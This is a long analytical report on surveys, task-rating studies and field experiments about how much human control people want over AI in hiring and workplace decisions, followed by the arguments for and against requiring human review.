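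More respondents expected AI to do better than humans at treating all applicants in the same way (47%) than expected it to do worse (15%), so opposition to AI did not come from a belief that managers were fairer. Among those who saw racial or ethnic bias in hiring as a problem, 53% thought more use of AI would reduce it and 13% thought it would make it worse, rising to 20% among Black adults. Respondents had less confidence in AI's judgement of individuals. 44% expected it to be worse than a person at seeing potential in an applicant who doesn't quite fit the job description, and 17% expected it to be better. Some said they would miss the "personal touch".

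A majority opposed using AI in the final decision, even though many of them expected it to be more consistent. Much of the public isn't worried that hiring software treats applicants unequally, so a vendor's evidence of equal treatment wouldn't address their objections. And 66% said they would be put off applying even if AI only helped an employer decide whom to hire.

### Choosing from a list

A question with several arrangements to choose from avoids some of these problems, since nobody can agree with all of them. But it limits people to the options the pollster has listed.

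ICS.AI's *UK employees want AI at work, but insist humans remain accountable* (2026) reports a survey of 2,000 UK employees. For important workplace decisions, 46% expected a human to sign off AI-generated recommendations, 37% expected humans to make the final decision with support from AI, and 7% were comfortable with fully autonomous decisions. ICS.AI did not report the views of the remaining 10%. The company sells AI systems to councils and universities, and its chief executive said human-in-the-loop models are "essential at this stage" because they let organisations expand AI responsibly.

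The first two answers, which together got 83%, both keep a human in the loop. A manager who signs off a recommendation starts from the software's answer, while one who decides with support may start from the employee's file. The larger group chose sign-off, which is convenient for a company selling AI recommendations. None of the published answers excludes AI altogether. That may be because the question concerned decisions where AI was already in use, leaving people who would rather keep it out with no obvious answer to choose.

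Resume Now, which sells tools for writing CVs, polled American workers on AI in hiring and promotion, and 63% chose no AI at all. Another 28% would accept AI with human oversight, and 9% would trust it more than managers. This doesn't prove that American workers are more opposed to AI than British ones, because ICS.AI asked about important decisions in general and offered different options. "With human oversight" could also mean anything from a manager reading a suggestion to one glancing at a log, so respondents who wanted real human judgement might have felt safer choosing no AI at all.

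The share of people who would leave the decision to AI varies little between polls. It was 7% in Pew's question on final hiring decisions, the UK survey and the 2023 Swiss study. A similar share, 9%, trust AI more than managers. In TeamViewer's survey, the figure was 4% for AI that fixes IT problems in the background. Wording strongly affects how much help from AI people will accept, but has much less effect on whether they want a person involved. The Eurobarometer found a higher share, 16%, for automatic firing, but its question offered no human alternative.

 

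### Change since 2022

Baumann and colleagues asked Swiss adults the same questions in two surveys, one of 1,514 people in January and February 2022 and one of 1,488 people in July and August 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. The table gives the average across seven kinds of decision, from detecting fake news to releasing prisoners.

| Best way to decide | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Human only | 18% | 26% |
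| Human decides with AI advice | 42% | 41% |
| AI decides, human checks | 30% | 26% |
| AI decides alone | 8% | 7% |

The share for human-only decisions rose, and the share for AI decisions with a human check fell by about half as much. No other arrangement's share changed by more than chance would explain.

The share of Swiss respondents who wanted only humans to decide varied widely between decisions. Baumann and colleagues report that in 2023 about 40% wanted only humans to choose applicants for interview, and about the same share wanted this for medical diagnosis, ending a therapy and releasing a prisoner. With those four at about 40% and the average for all seven at 26%, the other three (fake news, insurance premiums and loans) must have averaged roughly 5 to 10%. Respondents therefore distinguished sharply between decisions by how much was at stake, a difference that Workday's single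 statement about "significant risks" couldn't show. They were also less willing to accept AI in hiring than in medical diagnosis.

Two surveys can't show why opinion changed. Swiss news coverage of AI grew greatly between them, and by the second, 96% of respondents had heard of ChatGPT and 45% had tried it. Baumann and colleagues suspect that stories about made-up answers and bias made people more sceptical. Respondents with university degrees chose slightly less human control than others in 2023, whereas in the Eurobarometer, people with the longest education were most likely to consider each rule important. The two results are compatible if educated people accept more AI in a decision and also want clearer limits on it.

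The polls with figures for 2025 and 2026 measure related attitudes, and they don't suggest that the Swiss shift has reversed. Park (2026), in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, reports that 52% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in June 2026, up from 37% in 2021. The share who expected AI to lead to fewer jobs rose from 64% in 2024 to 71%. Quinnipiac University (2026) found in March that 21% of Americans thought they could trust AI-generated information most or almost all of the time, about the same as in April 2025.

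In Europe, by contrast, the share of Eurobarometer respondents who said robots and AI need careful management fell slightly, from 88% in March 2017 to 84% in 2024. "Careful management" is much vaguer than human control, though, and the share could have risen after 2022 despite the overall fall.

Meanwhile, more people have started using AI. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 178* (2025) found that 21% of workers did at least some of their work with AI in September 2025, up from 16% in October 2024. Pew's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found that 38% of employed adults used chatbots for tasks at work by February 2026, and that the share of all adults who used chatbots had risen from 33% in 2024 to 49%.

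Evidence from health care suggests that familiarity alone does not make people willing to let AI decide. Pasquini and colleagues (2026), in *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare*, surveyed 3,488 adults in June 2026 and found them generally open to AI for tasks from scheduling to diagnosis, but mostly opposed to letting it operate without human oversight. The managers in the Eurobarometer likewise approved of the technology more than most people did and were more supportive of rules on it.

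## Task ratings and choice experiments

In polls about human control, people judge a rule for everybody, usually with no particular task in mind. Two other designs come closer to measuring what people want for themselves. Researchers can ask workers to rate the tasks in their own jobs and say how much a person needs to contribute to each. Or they can let people choose between a human and an AI system, ideally when the choice has real consequences for them.

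### The Human Agency Scale

In the largest task-rating study, *Future of Work with AI Agents*, Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025) at Stanford University collected ratings of 844 tasks in 104 occupations from 1,500 US workers between January and May 2025. They took the tasks from O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of what each occupation involves, and kept only tasks that can be done on a computer and that workers do at least once a month. The study therefore excludes the warehouse worker in the earlier example, but it might cover the manager who reviews his figures.

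The researchers introduced the five-level Human Agency Scale to record the answers. The table applies each level to the same task from the study, payroll clerks correcting earlier mistakes in pay. The illustrations in the last column are not from the study.

| Level | Definition | What it could mean for a pay correction |
|---|---|---|
| H1 | The AI agent handles the task entirely by itself | The agent finds an underpayment, works out the back pay and pays it |
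| H2 | The agent needs minimal human input to perform at its best | The agent does the same, but a clerk confirms the amount first |
| H3 | Agent and human are equal partners and do better together than either alone | The agent does the sums, and the clerk checks the contracts and settles unclear cases |
| H4 | The agent needs human input to complete the task successfully | The clerk works out which errors to correct and how, and the agent calculates |
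| H5 | The agent cannot function without continuous human involvement | The clerk directs every step of every correction |

The scale describes how much a person contributes, not who makes the final decision. At H2 the clerk does almost nothing, but she is in the loop because no money moves until she confirms. At H4 she could do a lot of work on a case that another person or program then decides.

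The wording of the question is a second complication. Workers rated how much collaboration with the AI "would be needed to complete this task effectively", and Shao and colleagues treat the answer as the level the worker desires. But workers may want more or less collaboration than they think is needed. A payroll clerk may think an agent needs a lot of her help because it makes mistakes, and be delighted if it no longer did. Another may think the agent could do the task alone and still want to sign off each payment because her name is on the payroll.

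In 47 of the 104 occupations, workers chose H3, equal partnership, more often than any other level. Only editors chose H5 most often.

### One task, from the clerk's side

A payroll clerk in the study first confirmed that she had done the task herself; people who had not done it skipped the remaining questions. She then rated how worried she would be about losing her job if AI could do the task completely, and how much she enjoyed doing it. Finally, she rated how much she would want AI to do it for her, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (entirely). The researchers chose this order so that people would think about the drawbacks before giving this last rating.

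The average answer for correcting pay was 4.60, the third highest of all 844 tasks. The clerk next considered whether the task called for physical work, high-stakes decisions, specialist knowledge or dealing with people, and picked a level on the scale. If she picked H3 or above, she chose her reasons from a list, including that the task involves high-stakes decisions she wants to control.

The clerks wanted to hand nearly all of this task over to AI, even though an error can leave someone short at the end of the month and it seems like the sort of work people say a human should control. This may be because the important decision comes earlier, when somebody accepts that the employee was underpaid or agrees to a retroactive raise, and the clerk then carries it out. The employees waiting for their money did not rate the task.

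Secretaries gave one of the lowest ratings, 1.67, to setting work procedures or schedules and keeping track of the daily work of clerical staff. Algorithmic management software does similar work. The secretaries' reluctance might protect the staff whose work they track, but it might equally protect their own position, because they would lose the task.

Individual ratings like these come from very few people. The study included ten payroll clerks, and an average of exactly 4.60 requires at least five whole-number ratings, so it came from five to ten people. The 1.67 could have come from as few as three.

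The workers also disagreed with one another a great deal. Shao and colleagues fitted a statistical model that separated differences between tasks from differences between individual ratings, after accounting for age, income, attitudes to AI and other traits. The variance between tasks was 0.066 and the remaining variance was 1.254, so the task explained 0.066 / (0.066 + 1.254), or 5%, of the variance left after those adjustments. Two people rating the same task therefore differed almost as much as two people rating different tasks. The share was 40% among 238 tasks that the researchers selected for strong agreement and clear-cut averages, but selecting tasks this way was bound to raise it. The model covers the workers' wish for automation, not their answers on the scale, though the same workers answered both questions in the same survey. An employer who used such ratings to decide which tasks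 should have a human in charge would be relying on averages that many of its staff don't share.

### Workers and AI experts

Shao and colleagues also had 52 AI experts rate the same tasks, based on what existing systems could do. Nearly half of the experts were PhD students, and the rest worked in universities or the technology industry. At least two experts rated each task. Their agreement on the scale was only moderate, at 0.51 on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

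Workers rated the human's role higher than the experts did for 47.5% of tasks and the same for 26.9%, which leaves 25.6% where they rated it lower. The agreement is weak, because the two groups would have matched on 20% of tasks if both had picked among the five levels at random.

Workers' and experts' ratings can differ widely. Financial examiners, who check whether banks and other financial firms follow the law, most often chose H4 for their tasks, while the experts most often chose H1. Lawyers most often chose H3, and the experts H2. The difference ran the other way for aerospace engineers, who most often chose H3 where the experts chose H5, and for public relations specialists, who chose H3 where the experts chose H4. Workers wanted more human involvement than the technology requires for just under half the tasks, though summaries of the study usually omit that limit.

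Workers may know about exceptions and difficult cases that an outsider cannot see in a one-line task description. Self-interest may also affect both groups' ratings, since workers have jobs to protect and the experts have careers in AI. The ratings can't show whether knowledge or self-interest matters more. The experts were judging the systems of early 2025, and agents have become much more capable since, so experts would probably put many tasks lower on the scale now.

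Whether workers' ratings would also fall depends on why they wanted to be involved. In a short spoken interview at the start of the survey, 28% of participants expressed fears or other negative feelings about using AI in their daily work. Of these, 45% mentioned a lack of trust in its accuracy or reliability, 23% the fear of being replaced, and 16% the lack of human qualities. Better systems should reduce the first concern, but they would probably make the second worse and might not affect the third.

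Enjoyment is another reason to stay involved that has little to do with risk. In the Stanford data, workers were less keen to automate tasks they enjoyed. In *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?*, Ranjit, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked 202 US workers about 171 tasks. Workers associated the tasks most exposed to AI, as measured by patents, with creativity, happiness and freedom, and the less exposed ones with relationships and emotional awareness.

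Ranjit and colleagues also asked 197 developers which traits they would build into AI for the same tasks. The developers emphasised politeness, strictness and imagination, while the workers preferred systems that were straightforward, tolerant and practical. Both groups wanted AI that adapts to the individual. Strictness matters for human control because a strict system leaves its user less room to do things another way, even if she is formally in charge. The developers were people on a survey platform who worked mostly in software, data and IT, so they may have had no part in designing the products these workers use.

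### What users do with a chatbot

The Stanford group has since used the scale to study behaviour. For *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026), Shao, Zhao and colleagues analysed 249,834 conversations with Anthropic's chatbot on Claude.ai from late April and early May 2026. Anthropic ran the analysis, using an AI model to sort the conversations so that the researchers saw only grouped results.

The model placed 72% of conversations at H4, where the human leads and the AI assists, 18.2% at H1 or H2, and about 10% at H3 or H5. People kept the least control when making presentations, where 58.7% of conversations were at H1 or H2, compared with 4.9% when seeking personal medical guidance.

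These conversations don't establish that workers who say they want a partnership take charge in practice. A chatbot does nothing until someone types a request, which pushes conversations towards H4, and the researchers excluded Anthropic's agent products, which act more independently. The conversations came from consumer accounts and included schoolwork and private matters. The definition of H4 had also changed, from an agent that needs human input to a human who leads. The model's labels may also be inaccurate on conversations the researchers didn't check. For each trait, they compared its labels with their own on ten conversations and rewrote the instructions until all ten matched.

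The results on stakes are more useful, because they compare chatbot users with one another. People used the output unchanged in 21% of conversations with the lowest stakes and 13% of those with the highest. However, they reworked the output less often at the highest level (52%) than at the level below (60%), and asked for explanations more often (21% compared with 11%). The researchers worry that this shift could weaken human oversight where it matters most. It could also reflect the topics of the high-stakes conversations, since someone who asks about a contract or a tax filing may want to understand it.

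### What people would delegate

In the Stanford survey, people rated only work they already did. Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, also asked about tasks outside work. They surveyed 289 US adults between April and July. Each person saw one randomly chosen task from each of nine areas of life and rated how much of it they would want an AI system to do, from 0 (none) to 4 (the entire amount), if it could do all of it.

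Workplace tasks averaged 1.96, almost exactly "a moderate amount". Travel had the highest average (2.40) and mental health and emotional support the lowest (1.51). For workplace tasks, 32 people (11.1%) would have handed everything over to AI. Respondents were still willing to pay more for AI help at work than in any other area (a median of $15 for a one-time service), so their caution doesn't mean they saw no use for it.

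One of the five workplace scenarios was hiring, which the survey described as reviewing applicants, evaluating their CVs and organising candidates for consideration. The other four were expense claims, applying for jobs, monitoring computer systems for threats, and drafting messages about matters such as performance reviews. The average of 1.96 combines all five scenarios. Only about 58 people would have seen the hiring scenario, and those who had never hired anyone had to imagine doing so. Nobody rated it from the applicant's position.

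The respondents were unusually familiar with AI. All of them had used it, 88% said they were at least moderately knowledgeable about it, and 54% used language models daily or more often. Since people who trusted AI more also wanted to delegate more, ordinary employees would probably have given lower ratings.

Wheeler and colleagues conclude that people often want AI to carry out much of a task while a human keeps the final say, but only 8.8% of the 2,156 open-ended answers they could classify, across all nine areas, explicitly kept approval, review or a veto for a human. One respondent wanted the AI to work autonomously but to "approve and review major changes" personally. The question was how the AI should perform the task and didn't mention approval, so these people raised the subject unprompted. Many of the 66% who asked for help, suggestions or explanations would also have kept the decision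 without saying so. Still, the polls in which large majorities demand human control all mentioned the idea to people first.

The statistical results support the conclusion better. Once the researchers accounted for trust and other factors, wanting to be involved in a task was separate from wanting AI to do it. People who thought a task needed a lot of collaboration wanted AI to do just as much of it as people who thought it needed little. The estimated effect was 0.012 points on a 0-to-4 scale, well within the margin of error.

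### Dividing the say between manager and machine

*Human-Machine Collaboration in Managerial Decision Making* (2021), by Haesevoets, De Cremer and colleagues, reports research from before the current AI boom in which managers judged arrangements that varied how much weight a human and a machine had in a decision. The managers did not want to exclude machines. Their acceptance rose with the human's share up to about 70% and then levelled off.

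Giving a manager 70% of the weight in a decision doesn't guarantee human control. Suppose a manager scores an applicant at 60 out of 100, the software scores her at 30, and the company hires anyone with a weighted score of at least 55. Her weighted score is 0.7 × 60 + 0.3 × 30, or 51, so the company rejects her even though the manager would have hired her. Managers who accept a 30% share for the software may expect to hear its advice and then decide themselves, with the 30% describing how much they expect it to influence them. If the company builds the formula into its software, the software's score counts for 30% whether or not it persuades the manager.

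### Choosing who does the interview

The best evidence on real choices comes from job applicants. Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*, ran a field experiment with PSG Global Solutions, a recruitment firm that hires customer service staff in the Philippines for large American and European companies. The jobs paid about $280 to $435 a month. The firm received 70,884 applications between March and June 2025, and the researchers randomised the 67,056 eligible ones. They assigned 40,103 applicants to an interview by an AI voice agent and 13,557 to one by a human recruiter, and let the remaining 13,396 choose between the two.

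The AI agent followed the same interview guide as the recruiters. At the start of the call, it told the applicant that it was an AI and that a human recruiter would review the interview and make the hiring decision. Applicants then took a test of language and analytical skills. In all three groups, a recruiter reviewed the interview and test results and decided whether to make an offer.

Among the applicants with a choice, 78% chose the AI. The way the firm offered the choice may have raised that figure. Applicants could choose when they received the interview invitation, and if they didn't answer in time, the AI agent phoned, explained how it worked and asked them to choose. Someone already on the phone with the agent could do the interview right away, while choosing a human could mean another appointment. eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer* mentions convenience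 as a possible reason for the preference. But this effect would have to be very strong to produce 78% in a group that mostly wanted a human.

Applicants with lower test scores were more likely to choose the AI. *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring*, a later Chicago Booth project in the same research programme, suggests that offering applicants a choice of interviewer benefits firms and highly skilled applicants but leaves less experienced applicants worse off than if the firm assigned the interviewer. This is a reason to check whether a right to ask for a human interviewer would benefit all applicants.

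The AI interviews led to more hiring. Recruiters made offers to 9.73% of applicants in the AI group and 8.70% in the human group, a relative increase of 12%. Given the group sizes, the standard error of the difference is about 0.3 points, so the gap is very unlikely to be due to chance. Applicants in the AI group were also 18% more likely to start the job and 17% more likely to stay at least a month. When the firm's recruiters were asked to predict the results, 36% expected AI interviews to lead to fewer offers and 15% expected more.

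The recruiters knew which applicants the AI had interviewed, and they scored those interviews higher than their own. They may have been more lenient towards the AI's applicants, or harsher towards people they had met. If leniency were the whole explanation, the extra recruits should have been worse. But among applicants who accepted an offer, those from the AI group were 6% more likely to still be employed after a month. The revised version of *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2026) also reports that the productivity of the people hired didn't decline.

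These results come from one firm, one country and one kind of job, with very high staff turnover. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI in recruitment, lists the same limits. PSG Global Solutions supplied the data but had no role in the analysis, and Jabarian accepted an unpaid advisory post there after the study ended.

In the AI group, 5% of applicants ended the interview because they didn't want to talk to an AI, and technical problems affected another 7% of interviews. That 5% is far below the two-thirds of Americans who told Pew that AI in hiring would put them off applying. But these applicants had already applied when they learned who would interview them, so the experiment missed anyone who would have stayed away. Unlike people answering a poll, they may also have lost the job by refusing.

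In a hiring experiment described in *Better Together* (2025), only about a quarter of the applicants invited to an AI interview completed it. The interview took 30 to 40 minutes and came before any interview with a person, so the low completion rate could reflect the time involved as much as any dislike of AI.

### A step or the decision

The 78% of applicants who chose the AI could still have wanted a person to make the hiring decision, because a person made it either way. Their choice is much harder to reconcile with wanting no AI in hiring at all, as 63% of respondents did in the Resume Now poll, unless Filipino applicants for call-centre jobs see the matter very differently from American workers. In polls that asked about both uses, fewer Americans opposed AI that reviews applications than AI that makes the final choice.

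But the experiment can't show that applicants cared about having a human decide, because a human decided in every case and nobody could trade that for something else, such as a quicker answer. To test this, researchers would have to vary the interviewer and the decision-maker separately and let some applicants choose among the four combinations. If most still chose the AI interviewer when an AI would also decide, the surveys would have overstated how much people want human control. If they switched to the human interviewer, that would support the distinction between using AI for one step and letting it make the decision. None of the studies above did this, and it may be hard to find an employer willing to let an AI reject people for an experiment, except perhaps for low-paid jobs with constant vacancies.

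The experiment also shows that changing who carries out one step can change the decision. The researchers varied only who asked the questions, and a different set of people got job offers. In the transcripts, they found that the AI covered more topics on average and drew out more information relevant to hiring. When an AI had done the interviewing, recruiters gave less weight to the interview and more to the language test. According to eWeek, they also took about twice as long to review those interviews, which is part of the extra work of leaving the decision with a person. A recruiter who has never spoken to the applicant has to rely on what the AI collected and can't follow up on an answer it didn't pursue.

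*From Tool to Agent* (Lee, Lee and Mutlu, 2026) draws on interviews with 16 US workers who use AI systems in their jobs, and in some of their workplaces the software's output has already become the decision. Doctors described software that flags something on a scan and leaves the judgement to them, while bankers and loan officers described software that approves or refuses loans and leaves them to explain the result to the customer. In management, some systems' recommendations had become the expected course of action. Sixteen interviews can't show how common each arrangement is, but they do show that workers want different things depending on where the authority lies. The doctors wanted help checking the software's suggestions, whereas the bankers needed reasons they could pass on and alternatives they could offer. A loan officer who says she wants a human in control may be asking for the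 authority to make a decision that customers already hold her responsible for.

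## The arguments for and against requiring human control

A loan officer may want the final say because customers already hold her responsible. There are other reasons for human control, and they don't all lead to the same rule. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) lists nine roles that lawmakers might want a person to play in an automated decision. The person might correct errors, but might also give reasons, protect the dignity of those affected, take the blame, slow the process down or keep a job. The paper notes that a regulator may want a person involved without expecting more accurate decisions, and may even accept less accurate ones.

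So evidence that people are poor at reviewing software would defeat only some of the arguments for human control. The table lists five arguments that apply to employment decisions.

| Argument | Premises | Conclusion | Does it need reviewers to improve accuracy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catching errors | Software misses facts that matter in some cases. A person can know those facts and act on them. | A person should check decisions before they take effect. | Yes |
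| Answerability | Someone must answer for a decision that harms an employee. Nobody can blame or punish software. | A person must be responsible for the decision. | No |
| Being heard | An employee who may lose her job is owed a hearing by a decision-maker who can reconsider. Software can't give that kind of hearing. | A person must hear her and be able to change the decision. | No |
| Acceptance | Staff accept decisions more readily when a person stands behind them. Employers need that acceptance. | A person should make or endorse the decision. | No |
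| Keeping skills | People lose skills they don't use. Someone has to take over when the system fails. | People should go on making some decisions themselves. | Partly: they must do better than a failed system, not a working one |

### Catching errors

This argument is strongest when the warehouse manager keeps a slow picker on because she knows he has been covering the bay with the heaviest goods. Crootof and colleagues call this situational correction, in which a person overrides a software answer that would suit most people with the same figures but is wrong for this worker.

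They also describe what happened when nobody checked. Michigan used a system called MIDAS to find unemployment benefit fraud. It sent automatic questionnaires, often to mailboxes that people didn't monitor, and began taking money from their wages and tax refunds if they didn't reply. A later audit found that 93% of its accusations were wrong, compared with 44% where a human reviewer had taken part. The cases that reached staff may have differed from the rest, but the comparison suggests that review can remove many errors and still leave far too many.

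The classic objection to requiring human control comes from the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which looked at process plants and aircraft. Designers automated a job because they thought the operator unreliable, then asked the operator to watch the automation, which people do badly. Citing studies of vigilance, Bainbridge writes that even a highly motivated person can't keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

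Bainbridge's other point doesn't depend on people getting bored. If a company installs a system because it makes better decisions than the operator, the operator has no better standard for judging those decisions. She calls judging them "an impossible task".

The half-hour limit applies only loosely to a manager with forty dismissal notices in her inbox, because she isn't watching a dial and most of the notices can wait until tomorrow. The impossible task applies fully if she sees only the software's score and the figures behind it, but not if she knows something the software doesn't, such as who has been working in the heavy bay. The case for using review to catch errors therefore depends largely on whether the reviewer has information of her own.

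Human prejudice is a further problem. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) examined 41 policy documents and the research on whether people can do what these policies expect, and concluded that they mostly can't. In several parts of the United States, for example, judges often overrode recommendations to release defendants before trial, and often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. Green reads most experiments on reviewers as showing similar results.

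Human review can add errors. Suppose software recommends 1,000 dismissals and 50 of them are wrong. A manager reviews them all and cancels 30 of the 50, but she also cancels 38 of the 950 that were justified, because she likes those employees or distrusts the figures. The number of mistakes rises from 50 to 58. Review reduces the number of errors only if e × c is greater than (1 − e) × f, where e is the software's error rate, c is the share of its errors that the reviewer catches, and f is the share of its correct decisions that she reverses. In this example, e × c is 0.05 × 0.6 = 0.030, and (1 − e) × f is 0.95 × 0.04 = 0.038. The condition is harder to meet when the software is more accurate. If only 1% of its recommendations were wrong, a manager who caught 60% of the errors would have to reverse fewer than about 0.6% of the correct ones for review to reduce errors.

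This argument for not overruling a more accurate system is a good one for many decisions, but it assumes that all errors are equally bad. Without review, the company wrongly dismisses 50 people. With review, it wrongly dismisses 20 and keeps 38 whom it had reason to dismiss. Anyone who thinks wrongly dismissing someone is more than about 1.3 times as bad as wrongly keeping someone should prefer the review. The review works because the manager in the example can only cancel dismissals. If she could also add names, people could lose their jobs because of her prejudices.

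Review also takes time. At fifteen minutes a file, the manager would spend 250 hours, or a little over eight for each wrongful dismissal she prevented. That seems reasonable for a dismissal, but too long for catching an error in a shift swap. The delay may be useful, since one of the nine roles Crootof and colleagues list for humans is to slow automated decisions down.

### What a reviewer needs

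Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) give the most developed reply to Bainbridge and Green in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*. They accept that many reviewers fail and ask what would let one succeed. They take the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and argue that a person does this effectively if and only if they meet four conditions.

- **Causal power:** they can change the system or its effects. A cancel button that the company ignores doesn't count.
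- **Epistemic access:** they know enough about the situation to see a risk and to know what would reduce it.
- **Self-control:** they can choose an action and carry it out, which a person who is exhausted or numbed by boredom may be unable to do.
- **Fitting intentions:** they want to reduce the risk, while giving proper weight to other interests.

A warehouse manager could easily have the power to cancel a dismissal but meet none of the other conditions for effective oversight. She may see a score without the reasons for it, go through the list at the end of a twelve-hour shift, and have a bonus that depends on her team's picking rate. Sterz and colleagues give a similar example from hiring, where the same person must prevent unfairness and also invite only the best candidates. If the system unfairly ranks some candidates too low, inviting them looks to that person like lowering the standard.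 A rule meant to make reviewers careful can also backfire. If a manager has to write a report whenever she overrides the software but not when she agrees with it, she may let through a decision she knows she should stop.

Employers control some of this. A manager can decide what she thinks of a case before the software shows its recommendation, so that the score doesn't influence how she reads the file. Green also finds this promising, though he warns that training reduces automation bias without removing it. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) applies the four conditions to the design of overseers' jobs and concedes that designers may not be able to prevent conflicts of interest. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) objects to treating variation in how people act as a fault to remove, since few common safety measures would work without it. The manager who departs from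 the usual procedure to ask about the heavy bay is an example of such variation.

The argument that human control catches errors still holds only in workplaces that meet the four conditions. Sterz and colleagues do not say how much of each condition is enough in a given setting.

### Answerability

Software can't lose its job or appear before a tribunal, so an employee harmed by one of its decisions has nobody to hold to account unless a person is responsible for that decision. This would be true even if the software were always at least as accurate as a manager. However, the person blamed for a decision may never have had control over it.

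*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) names this problem after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash, because the person nearest the machine takes the blame, which protects the technology's reputation. In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The software had misclassified her, and Uber's system had disabled the car's own safety features, which would probably have stopped it in time. Soon afterwards, the local police chief said Uber was probably not at fault and would not rule out charges against the safety driver. The driver had looked down just before the crash, but Uber had also given her the kind of monitoring task that Bainbridge says people can't do.

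Elish's evidence is a handful of accidents, so it shows that the pattern exists but not how common it is. She also gives a counterexample from the 1980s, when a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses and newspapers blamed the computer. The technicians had no way of seeing the malfunction, and investigators had traced the fault to the manufacturer by the time the public heard about it, almost two years after the first overdose. Operators are most exposed to blame when an accident is sudden and public. A wrongful dismissal usually isn't, but the manager could still be blamed because it leaves a document with their name on it.

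Signing off on a decision doesn't make a person answerable for it, either. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, describes an imaginary HR executive, Herbert, who rejects an applicant, April, because an accredited hiring system recommended it. The system is biased against Black women, but Herbert has good reason to trust it. He can't see how it reached its recommendation, so he can explain why he followed it but not why it rejected April. He didn't know that he was discriminating, and the rejection isn't evidence of his own values. Kozlovski concludes that Herbert is just a messenger, even though the decision was formally his.

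The best-known reply covers more than the person who signs. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) developed their account for weapons but intended it for other systems too. They set two necessary conditions for meaningful human control. The first, tracking, requires the system to respond to the human moral reasons that matter in the situation, so that its behaviour would change if those reasons did. Their example of a failure is an image classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. It was usually right, but it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. Software that judges effort by items picked per hour has the same defect, because it would rate a man lifting heavy boxes as lazy.

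The other condition, tracing, requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understand what it can do, what effects it may have, and that others may justly blame them for those effects. Herbert doesn't meet it. The colleague who bought the hiring system might, if she knew how to test it for bias and accepted that this was her job.

On this account, a person doesn't have to exercise control at the moment of decision. Davidovic (2023), in *On the purpose of meaningful human control of AI*, reaches a similar view by asking what the control is for. If the aim is safety, evidence about what works should determine where the person sits in the process, but an organisation has more freedom if the aim is to assign responsibility. Answerability can therefore justify human control even if reviewers catch no errors, but it doesn't by itself require a human in the loop. An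 employer could provide it by naming someone who understands the dismissal software, has the power to change it, and accepts responsibility for every dismissal it makes.

This also answers part of Elish's worry, because responsibility then goes to someone with real control. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) likewise argues that these arrangements often fail for reasons outside the human's control, and that the law should assign responsibility in a way that avoids "scapegoating". Overseers seem to notice whether they have real control. In *Don't blame me* (2026), participants with no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less causally connected to a drone crash than those with one.

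Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven admit that a system can be under meaningful human control and still pursue bad goals, so a company that sets brutal targets on purpose could pass both tests. Kozlovski argues that there is often no right choice between two applicants for a system to track, because neither is better and they aren't exactly equal either. He discusses the view of the philosopher Ruth Chang, who thinks a person can settle such a choice by committing to one option. If she is right, people have a reason to make the close calls in hiring even if AI predicts performance better.

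### Being heard

An employee who loses her job needs reasons to decide whether to accept or contest the decision. Crootof and colleagues point out that people are also more likely to see a process as legitimate if they can tell their own side. *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* (2022) describes her claim as a right to be a case the rule doesn't fit. Whether a rule respects that right depends on how far it considers the individual, how uncertain it is, and how much harm a mistake would do, all of which call for more care in a dismissal than in a rota.

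The legal scholar Aziz Huq rejects a general right to a human decision. According to The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision*, he sees no reason to prefer human errors unless machine errors are harder to correct, and calls for "better machines rather than their substitution with humans". But he accepts that people may still make some decisions better than machines.

Appeals to a human could make outcomes worse. Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong* gives the hypothetical example of wealthy parents who object to low grades that their children deserved. If flawed human reviewers gave in to them, the total number of errors would rise. At work, the employees most likely to appeal may be those who have a union representative or argue well, rather than those the software has treated worst. An employer could reduce this problem by offering every employee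 a hearing before dismissal.

It is harder to say why software couldn't hold the hearing. Solove and Matsumi (2024) argue that automated decisions rely too much on what can be put into numbers, and that decisions about people involve emotional and moral considerations that algorithms may never be able to weigh. They also accept that people often review algorithms badly. The point about numbers is fair for a system that counts items picked, but much less convincing for a current language model, which could read the warehouse worker's letter and ask him which bay he had been working in, even on a day when his manager was too busy to open it.

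If a hearing is only a way of collecting facts, the argument for a human decision depends on accuracy, and software may be more accurate. Another argument doesn't depend on accuracy: a worker who may lose his livelihood is owed a decision by someone who understands what that would mean to him and who has to face him afterwards. Davidovic describes a similar view in the debate on weapons, where some hold that dignity requires a human to make the final decision to kill, and notes that dignity may also matter in end-of-life care and social services. Dismissal is far less grave than killing, and people can reasonably disagree about whether the principle extends to it. If it does, having a named person somewhere in the company isn't enough, and a human has to be in the loop for each dismissal.

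### Acceptance

Employers have a practical reason to keep people in charge. Green cites studies in which people considered decisions by algorithms less fair and less trustworthy than human ones, and found it dehumanising to be evaluated by an algorithm. The polls in earlier sections suggest that many employees would feel the same. This reason holds even if managers are poor at reviewing decisions, as long as staff feel better when a manager is involved.

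That is also its weakness, because a manager who signs without reading would do just as well. Davidovic acknowledges that in some cases the appearance of control may be the only benefit. For example, a back-up driver in an autonomous vehicle might be worth having to reassure pedestrians, even if the driver makes no difference to safety.

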